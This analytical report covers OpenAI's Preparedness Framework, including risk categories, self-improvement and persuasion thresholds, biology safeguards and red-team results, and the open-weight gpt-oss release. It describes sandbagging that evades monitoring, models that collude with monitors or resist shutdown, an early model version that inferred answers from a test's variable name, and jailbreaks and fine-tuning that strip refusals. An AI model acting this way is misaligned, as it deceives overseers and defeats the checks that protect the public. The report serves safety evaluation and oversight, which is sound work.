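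Because neither model was rated High, OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, but it still added a new biology monitor. In a test, the monitor caught all but 4 of 309 unsafe conversations that testers had produced in about a thousand hours. OpenAI noted that the test did not simulate attackers who change their approach after being blocked.

### What OpenAI lost with the lower levels

Mowshowitz accepted that the Low and Medium levels had little operational use, but regretted losing them as a way to compare models and to ask how dangerous Medium itself might be. The system cards still provide some of that information, including individual scores. OpenAI's conclusion that o3 could help experts reproduce a known biological threat, for example, is close to the 2023 definition of Medium.

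The ratings no longer show increases in capability below High. GPT-4o solved 1% of professional-level hacking challenges, and o3 solved 59%. The challenges and the number of attempts differed somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap. The 2025 framework would put both models in the same group for cybersecurity, below High.

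## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion and start tracking AI self-improvement?

In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the category that had made GPT-4o a Medium-risk model, and made AI self-improvement one of the three Tracked Categories. It based both changes on a new list of five criteria.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

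- Plausible: someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible route ends in severe harm, as the framework defines it.
- Net new: with the tools of 2021, the same people could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

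A capability that fails these criteria can still become a Research Category if it could contribute to severe harm.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected to the whole approach because he thought it hopeless to defend only against dangers one can describe in advance. The 2023 sample scorecard had a row for "unknown unknowns", but now a danger that nobody can describe fails the plausibility criterion, so OpenAI can add it only after discovering it. It is hard to say what staff would have tested for in that row, but it at least reminded them that the list was incomplete.

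### Nuclear weapons and autonomy

OpenAI gives reasons for each change but mostly doesn't say which criterion decided it. For nuclear weapons, the deciding criterion was almost certainly measurability. Much of the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI also mentions physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, which make it less plausible that a chatbot's advice would be what enables someone to build a bomb.

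OpenAI also moved radiological weapons to the Research Categories, but gave much less argument for doing so. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and needs no secret design, so the reasons OpenAI gives for nuclear weapons barely apply. Perhaps the harm would not be severe enough to track, but OpenAI doesn't make that case. Mowshowitz accepted both moves because he considers biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats.

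OpenAI split the old model autonomy category into three, one of which is AI self-improvement. It tracks self-improvement because it considers a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration in AI capabilities plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. On severity, it says only that the consequences could be severely harmful and hard to predict. The harm from faster research would be indirect and would come later, if new abilities arrived faster than OpenAI could test and control them.

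The other two parts, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, became Research Categories because OpenAI thinks its accounts of how they would cause harm are not yet mature enough. For now, each part fails to meet the plausibility or the measurability criterion. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed and pointed to RepliBench, a benchmark for autonomous replication released the same week, as a sign that models were close to this ability. RepliBench suggests that researchers can measure the ability, but it does not show what severe harm would follow from it.

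### What the Research Categories can trigger

For all five Research Categories, OpenAI commits to working out the threats in more detail, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. It also lists a potential response for each category.

| Research Category | What a model could do | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | Require a safeguards report on misalignment for any model at High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
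| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests from how it performs in real use | Find a testing method that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, collude with the models that monitor it, or sabotage safeguard code | Require the safeguards for High and Critical models to withstand this |
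| Nuclear and radiological | Help create a radiological threat, or help someone develop a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Sandbagging could affect every rating, because a model that deliberately does badly on a test may stay below the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The Research Category covers both the ability and the tendency to sandbag. This finding was only about ability, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's own rules called for the cautious upper bound. OpenAI did calculate one for biology by counting refusals as correct answers, but this does not correct for deliberate mistakes.

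### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion because persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It referred to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that persuasion failed the severity criterion. Mowshowitz thought the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion was the one requiring harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable".

His reading is more convincing. A stolen election or a financial panic could plausibly cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI tracks self-improvement even though its route to harm is equally indirect. But people can change their minds and vote a government out. In OpenAI's study of GPT-4o's voice, the effects on opinion had almost disappeared after a week.

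Mowshowitz replied that persuasion can be hard to remedy, because people who have been convinced may not want anyone to correct them. A model at the old Critical level for persuasion could presumably convince people that it was not dangerous. He expected the problem to start well below that level.

Instead of testing models for persuasion before release, OpenAI relies on rules and on catching people who break them. It bans using its products for political campaigning and lobbying. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits them from manipulating people's political views. Staff also investigate influence operations, in which a government or other group secretly tries to steer public opinion.

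OpenAI also argues that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. It helps steer C2PA, a group that develops technical records of where media came from, and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such records can help expose a fake photograph, but they do little about persuasive arguments from a chatbot that doesn't hide what it is.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the change for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said that persuasion could be existentially dangerous for children and people with little understanding of AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for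 Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems came closer to posing it.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought terms of service were a reasonable way for OpenAI to deal with persuasion, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and much less clear-cut than help with a chemical attack. Persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

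Experiments from 2026 have strengthened Bogen's point. OpenAI kept o3-mini below High because it did not outperform top human writers, a reason that would be hard to give now. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

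Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested it on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

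The second experiment gives some support to OpenAI's position, since the same technology had a large or a tiny effect depending on how people encountered it. Tests before release can't predict how customers will use a model. But an organisation could hold openly persuasive conversations with millions of people, and OpenAI would have to notice and stop them after they had begun.

Neither experiment shows how persuasion could lead to thousands of deaths, so it may still not belong among the Tracked Categories. OpenAI's decision not to make it a Research Category is much harder to understand, because those categories are for capabilities that don't meet the tracking criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI has explained only why persuasion didn't meet the tracking criteria.

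### Manipulation returns in 2026

OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation", one of four systemic risks listed in its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework defines this as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. Nuclear and radiological threats also returned, as part of CBRN.

OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for the other three risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new, although it rated its models for persuasion as early as 2024. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI now recognises manipulation as a systemic risk, but has not said how manipulative a model would have to be for the company's duties to change.

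### How fast is Critical?

A model reaches High in self-improvement when it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to a 2024 baseline. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model needs far less ability to help this much than to do the assistant's job. A model that can't run a project alone might still save a researcher as much time as a good engineer would, by doing many small tasks quickly.

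He also questioned the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, but measures its help with research against a 2024 baseline. He thought that with a 2021 baseline for research, models would already have been very close to the High threshold in April 2025. He would have preferred a threshold stated as a percentage speedup, and guessed that one strong assistant per researcher might speed up work by 50 to 100%.

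The Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it either by a superhuman research agent or by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping this up for several months.

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace. That is five times the 2024 pace, so a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three months, or 13 weeks, OpenAI would get through 3.25 generations before it met the condition, which would have taken 65 weeks at the 2024 pace. If it means six months, OpenAI would get through 6.5 generations, or two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace.

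This assumes a constant speed, but each new model might speed up work on the next. If each generation took a fifth less time than the one before, the first four would take 4 + 3.2 + 2.6 + 2.0 = 11.8 weeks, which fits within the three months. Mowshowitz also estimated three generations, and probably at least four, and concluded that this sign would come far too late to be useful.

OpenAI calls the speed condition a lagging indicator, so it presumably hopes to spot a superhuman agent first. But AI could speed up research a lot without meeting either condition. At four times the 2024 pace, a generation of models would take five weeks, and OpenAI could produce ten in a year without meeting the speed condition.

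The 2023 threshold was lower and did not require superhuman ability. A model was Critical for autonomy if it could do AI research entirely by itself, for instance by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. A model also qualified if it could steal its own weights, or survive and copy itself at a profit with minimal human instruction.

### How OpenAI tests for self-improvement

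OpenAI introduced its current tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. Models were close to the maximum score on one older test, and another contained problems that they could not solve under the test conditions. The new set has five parts:

- Research debugging: the model has to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days.
- KernelGen 1P: it writes fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware.
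- NanoGPT: it makes a small language model train faster on a single graphics processor.
- PostTrainBench Lite: it has five hours and one processor to improve an open model on a benchmark.
- MLE-Bench Revised: it solves 72 machine learning problems in the style of online competitions.

These tests measure a model's skills, while the threshold concerns its effect on a whole company's research. NanoGPT, for example, is scored by the share of training time saved, and the best human solution saves 72.38%. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI cautioned that success at training such a small model does not show that an AI can design and run frontier-scale training.

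GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold for High in self-improvement, and it rated the model below High. Its discussion of the result did not state the threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether Astra missed it by one bug or by nine. For a biology test in the same system card, OpenAI gave both the threshold, 54%, and the reason for it, the score of the 80th-percentile expert.

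Eleven weeks later, on 17 November 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first externally released OpenAI model to reach High in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, was below High, as was the GPT-5 series.

### Do the ratings fit OpenAI's reports on its own research?

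In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High and announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Both statements can be true, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But the High threshold is defined by total impact, and a researcher can run many automated interns at once.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The task lengths are based on how long a person would take. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A good mid-career engineer would surely finish more than half of such short tasks, so these results support a rating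 below High if the agents are compared with one engineer's skill.

The case is weaker if judged by impact. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is as much as many companies would pay for a very good engineer. However, OpenAI's costs are presumably lower, and heavy use does not prove an equal benefit. Researchers may also delegate the tasks they expect an agent to do well.

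The September rating was therefore defensible, but probably a close call. The threshold depends on how much faster OpenAI's researchers work than in 2024, and OpenAI did not publish an estimate of that. The October figures may also include models more capable than GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's staff can use new models to speed up research well before release. The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first *external* release at High does not rule out that an internal model reached High earlier.

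The High rating had little formal effect. For a model rated High in self-improvement, the 2025 framework requires only security against theft, which GPT-6.2 Astra already needed because it was rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. OpenAI did increase its monitoring and alignment checks. Mowshowitz credited the company for admitting the rating but did not expect the measures to be enough if they were most needed.

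Reaching the Critical threshold would have much larger consequences, because the duty to halt development applies there. In its September report, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A system that fully automated OpenAI's research would be at or near that threshold.

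## How did OpenAI decide that its first High-capability biology models were safe to release?

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first model it treated as having High capability in biology. GPT-5 followed three weeks later. OpenAI could no longer rely on its models' limitations to prevent severe harm, so it had to argue that its safeguards would do so.

### What counts as evidence in a Safeguards Report

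That argument goes into the Safeguards Report, which pairs each route to severe harm with safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. For misuse, staff rely on the three claims in the table. OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Possible safeguards | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model | Training the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks; removing dangerous material from its training data | How much effort attackers need to succeed; how often jailbreaks turned up in earlier releases; results from jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
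| Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Automated monitors; blocked answers; human investigators; bans; reports to the police | The share of harmful exchanges the monitors catch, and the share of alarms that are correct; how fast staff respond and fix known jailbreaks; how many accounts a tester can open undetected |
| Trust-based access: the people with access won't misuse it | Identity checks; vetted customers; usage limits | Widening access in stages while watching for abuse |

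Measuring how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards gives much better evidence than counting past jailbreaks. A determined enough attacker may get past any safeguard, so OpenAI needs to know how determined that attacker must be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman pointed out that counting past jailbreaks can't give much evidence that safeguards would stop a sophisticated team from repeatedly jailbreaking a new model.

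The evidence for trust-based access is the weakest, because it comes from releasing the model and seeing what happens. OpenAI wrote the framework for harms where that approach is too dangerous. Starting with a small group limits exposure, but one user with bad intentions could be enough to cause such harm.

### How safe is safe enough?

The framework doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable or how "confident" the Safety Advisory Group must be in the safeguards before it recommends release. Reviewers would be following the framework whether they accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance of severe harm each year or insisted on one in a million, and whether they were 70% or 99% sure of their estimate.

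Stein-Perlman found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Without a required level, he argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Still, there is a good case for relying on judgement. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate a rate. To produce a probability, OpenAI would have to guess how many people want to make such a weapon, how many could do the laboratory work, and how much a chatbot would improve their chances. OpenAI conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that even its capability assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions". Modest changes to several guesses could change the estimate a hundredfold, so a company that wanted to release a model could easily choose assumptions that made the estimate meet the target.

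Safeguards can also fail suddenly. A monitor may catch nearly everything until someone discovers a trick that defeats it, and last month's success rate is then a poor guide to how well it works. Reviewers who are free to use their judgement can take the new trick into account.

These are good reasons not to demand a single probability, but they don't explain why OpenAI can't publish standards for individual safeguards. Under the framework, staff are already supposed to choose an efficacy threshold for each one. OpenAI disclosed in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had set its first monitor to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, but it gave no minimum for the second monitor, which decides whether the content is dangerous.

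### The warning in June 2025

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High capability in biology. It said it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

OpenAI planned to train its models to refuse explicit requests for help with weapons. For dual-use questions, whose answers could help medical researchers or an attacker, the models would give the general public high-level explanations but withhold step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. Monitors would block suspicious answers, and staff would investigate some of the users.

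The company also hired red teamers, people who try to defeat safeguards. It found that most of them couldn't judge whether an answer about biology was dangerous, and that most biologists had little experience attacking models, so it paired red teamers with biologists for the most sophisticated tests. The board's Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the approach. OpenAI was already running early versions of the safeguards on o3, which it still rated below High.

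Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient, and that "we basically need, like, near perfection". People would have to catch whatever the automated systems missed and act before any harm occurred.

In August 2026, OpenAI cited the June notice as its precedent for announcing early that Astra might have Critical hacking ability.

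### Treating ChatGPT Agent as High

ChatGPT Agent could search the web, operate a browser and run code. When OpenAI released it on 17 July, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, on the advisory group's recommendation. It reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together push a model over it.

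Fortune (2025) blurred this distinction. It reported that OpenAI had classified the product as High and explained that this meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices, whereas OpenAI had said only that the model might be able to.

The test results were mixed. OpenAI ran most of them on a "helpful-only" version, which it had trained not to refuse:

- **Virology troubleshooting:** on 350 questions about laboratory experiments, the model did no better than its predecessors. All of them, even GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
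- **Published laboratory procedures:** it scored higher than any earlier model at finding errors, but remained below the median expert. OpenAI had previously put o3 with web access just above that expert, then lowered o3's score after removing more answers that the model could have looked up.
- **Hands-on knowledge:** like o3, it beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus score.

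SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a clearer improvement on tasks that depended on searching the literature. It chose ten very hard questions of this kind, and ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio also found that ChatGPT Agent was better than o3 at identifying which approaches would cause the most harm for the least effort.

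Technical problems affected part of this assessment. During testing, the product apparently changed and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches. It scored below o3 on two sets of questions, so those scores may understate what the model could do.

Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with the helpful-only version. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. But the experts worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

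On this evidence, it was reasonable to treat the model as High. If that was a mistake, OpenAI would spend money on unnecessary safeguards and block some legitimate research, whereas wrongly treating the model as below High could mean releasing a dangerous model without enough protection. *Risky Business*, a review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the classification as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need, but questioned whether the safeguards would work.

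The same reasoning could have applied to o3 three months earlier. *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch's review of the system card, noted that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI had not said what result would have led it to rate o3 High, and a precautionary rating let it leave that unspecified.

### The layers of protection

OpenAI worked with outside biosecurity experts to map how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, and where an AI model could help. They looked for critical steps, meaning steps that an attacker can't skip, that many kinds of attacker would face, and where AI would make a central difference. The map covered both novice and expert attackers creating known biological threats, although the High threshold mentions only novices.

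OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. It therefore built several layers of protection, each of which gave it another chance to notice:

- **Training:** the model refuses all requests for help with weapons and gives no detailed, usable help on dangerous dual-use topics.
- **Topic classifier:** a fast model checks whether each exchange concerns biology, and passes it on if so.
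- **Reasoning monitor:** a slower, more capable model judges how dangerous the content is and can block it.
- **Account enforcement:** automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans them, and may report extreme cases to the police.
- **Repairs:** a team fixes jailbreaks that it finds in real conversations, on social media or through a bounty programme.

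The two monitors checked all of ChatGPT Agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI later used them for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI did not test them again because they were the same monitors. The table shows OpenAI's results for both releases.

| Test | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
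| Safe answers to prompts written by expert red teamers | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| Safe answers to high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| Biology content caught by the topic classifier | 96.0% | Not retested |
| Dangerous content caught by the reasoning monitor | 83.8% | Not retested |

The last figure comes from examples that OpenAI chose to be hard, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor. The monitor missed about one in six of the dangerous examples, which looks far from Heidecke's "near perfection". It should do better on ordinary traffic, although OpenAI gave no figure for that.

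An attacker would also need many answers. If each dangerous answer had an independent 16.2% chance of getting past the monitor, five in a row would get past about once in 9,000 tries. But the chances are not independent, because an attacker with a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any question, might get the fifth answer as easily as the first. OpenAI therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

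The monitor also raised many false alarms, since only 64.7% of the test content it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes block harmless biology to catch more dangerous material.

### What the red teams found in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI asked 16 people with relevant PhDs to try to get dangerous help from an early version of ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards on. They submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI reported that before release it had fixed the problem in each case or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

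The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing and repair, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI let the institute see its monitors' reasoning and the text of its policies, which gave the institute an advantage over ordinary attackers. OpenAI patched all seven attacks and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

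FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT Agent. It found three partial weaknesses, each of which defeated some layers of safeguards but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model during reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. Even so, it considered ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

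These tests clearly improved the product, but they are weaker evidence that the final version was safe. AI Lab Watch pointed out that after OpenAI fixed the known weaknesses, it was unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. The evidence would have been much stronger if testers had found seven universal attacks in early versions and then failed to find any in the last one.

OpenAI also sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement system. The system queued all the active red teamers for human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but the red teamers did not spend weeks trying to look like ordinary customers. AI Lab Watch doubted that bans would work, because people can use several accounts. The framework suggests testing how many accounts a red teamer can create undetected, but OpenAI published no such result for ChatGPT Agent.

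### Could novices get useful help?

In another study, OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Agent, with its safeguards in place, helped people without a background in biology. Participants took two quizzes, each an hour long, on making anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They could use search engines and other ordinary resources for both quizzes, and ChatGPT Agent for one of them.

| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT Agent | Average with ChatGPT Agent |
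|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and found no sign of one. It later said this showed that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". The study is fairly good evidence against a large benefit, but OpenAI's claim goes too far because the abrin scores are compatible with a smaller one.

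The study was also too short to represent the danger OpenAI had identified. An attacker might question the model for months, while these participants had at least a day to get used to the model and then an hour for each quiz. The participants also used the version with safeguards, so the study can't show whether the underlying model had reached High capability.

### Why OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable

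OpenAI accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after the release. It considered this risk sufficiently minimised, mainly because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who looked for them might lose their accounts, and OpenAI expected to discover and fix any that became public.

The red-teaming gives some support to the first reason. The third does not help much against an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret, although OpenAI might still notice the jailbreak in its traffic. According to AI Lab Watch, the shakiest part of OpenAI's argument was the assumption that users couldn't persistently jailbreak the system.

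The estimate that an attack would take weeks or months also matters here, because a slow attack would give OpenAI time to respond. But SecureBio found that its virologists could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single request more effectively than with earlier models. The laboratory work would still take time, but an attacker might need fewer conversations, giving OpenAI fewer chances to catch the attacker.

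OpenAI also listed some smaller risks. Users might assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless-looking pieces, but the company judged this risk low because of the novice study. Users might also briefly see forbidden information while the agent worked, but OpenAI thought this was unlikely to reveal enough detail to be useful. The advisory group concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. It had the full Safeguards Report, while the public got a summary without the details that might help attackers.

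### GPT-5: High capability as a rehearsal

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI also treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having High capability in biology. OpenAI again had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, and described it as still "on the cusp". Its main reason this time was to prepare for future updates that might be more capable.

The tests support that description. On SecureBio's main virology test, the model scored 41.4%, compared with 42.0% for o3 and 22.6% for human experts. On a new set of questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, it scored one percentage point higher than o3. SecureBio's experts found the helpful-only versions of the two models broadly similar.

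In August, OpenAI treated a model as High even though it was about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in April. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's safeguards were ready by then. Using them was sensible, but the rating reflected OpenAI's preparations at least as much as any change in the danger.

GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. In those products, OpenAI might see only the developer's account, not the person asking the questions. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers could use to tell their users apart, and reserved the right to cut off developers who refused to use it after repeated dangerous requests.

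OpenAI has agreed with some customers not to keep the model's answers. It still screens those answers for dangerous biology, but without a stored record it would presumably find it harder to spot someone who spreads their questions over several weeks.

Red teamers attacked GPT-5 in several ways:

- **Specialists using the API:** 19 people with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one for every 8.2 hours of work. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.
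- **A public competition:** participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58. It said the other two were not really dangerous.
- **FAR.AI:** in 80 hours, its testers found several partial weaknesses and a possible way past the whole monitoring system, but this made the model's answers much worse.
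- **The UK AI Security Institute:** its testers found several ways to overcome the model's refusals, and one jailbreak that evaded every layer.

OpenAI was still patching that last jailbreak when it published the system card. It also planned to fix some of the problems FAR.AI found after the models were released. It argued that anyone developing the institute's jailbreak would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account.

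This shows what "sufficiently minimize" means better than the framework's text does. OpenAI's robustness claim was that users could not cause severe harm through the routes it had mapped. With a complete bypass known and not yet fixed, the case for release depended heavily on catching attackers while they were still experimenting. That may well have been enough, especially as the institute had inside information. But OpenAI was judging how quickly it would notice attackers, and it published no response times that an outsider could use to check that judgement.

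### Biology ratings since GPT-5

OpenAI has since expanded access for users it trusts. In 2025, it planned to give vetted researchers versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer detailed dual-use questions but still refuse to help with weapons. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research (OpenAI, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, 2026). OpenAI sponsors access to the model for trusted developers working on defences such as detecting outbreaks early.

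OpenAI has made its rules for the general public depend more on the user. In September 2026, it reported that it had trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from people its systems flag as potentially high-risk.

OpenAI treated Astra as High capability in biology and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November. For each main test, it now publishes the score that would indicate High capability, based on how well human experts do. Astra refused many questions, so the last column gives OpenAI's cautious upper bound on the model's scores.

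| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of the adjustment. But OpenAI called the High rating precautionary and said laboratory studies might change it. It also thought two of the three tests Astra passed might have become too easy to be informative. More than a year after ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI still had not established that any of these models could guide a novice through the work, and written tests probably can't settle that question.

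OpenAI did not treat Astra as Critical. It tested the model on four skills that might help someone design a new pathogen, such as predicting how well a coronavirus would enter the cells of different mammals. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest when predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On the coronavirus test, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

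These thresholds are provisional. OpenAI found them difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It had just replaced two older tests. One was flawed because some early versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from a variable name in the test software.

SecureBio's results were less reassuring. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, and was the first model it had tested that could generate workable protein designs within the limits on time and computing power. The helpful-only version slightly beat the previous record on a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to detect dangerous orders. One of its answers was the first to earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted it would work reliably in practice.

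## How did OpenAI apply the framework to a model whose weights anyone can download?

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, run them and train them further. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. Sam Altman had announced the release in March, but Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reported that OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in July because of security concerns. OpenAI focused its tests on the larger, more capable model, gpt-oss-120b (gpt-oss for short).

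### Why the usual safeguards fail

OpenAI had justified releasing ChatGPT Agent by pointing to safeguards that it ran itself, such as monitors, human reviewers and bans. None of these work once someone has downloaded a model. gpt-oss runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, so a user could question it for months without OpenAI seeing any of the exchanges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that if OpenAI discovered a dangerous use, it could not fix the copies people had already downloaded or "revoke access".

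OpenAI found that gpt-oss, as released, gave safe answers to a set of known jailbreaks about 98 to 99% of the time, much like its closed model o4-mini. But an attacker can train the model to stop refusing, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The released model scored about 0% on long questions about making a biological weapon because it always refused to answer. After extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, it refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.

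OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, which might seem more durable because a model can't output what it never learned. It roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources as well, but the halving made little difference. After OpenAI removed their refusals, gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well on biology, even though o4-mini had been trained on the full amount.

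The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI can't protect weights it gives away, so a High rating would in practice have ruled out releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore needed to show that the model would stay below High even after an attacker had modified it.

### Playing the attacker

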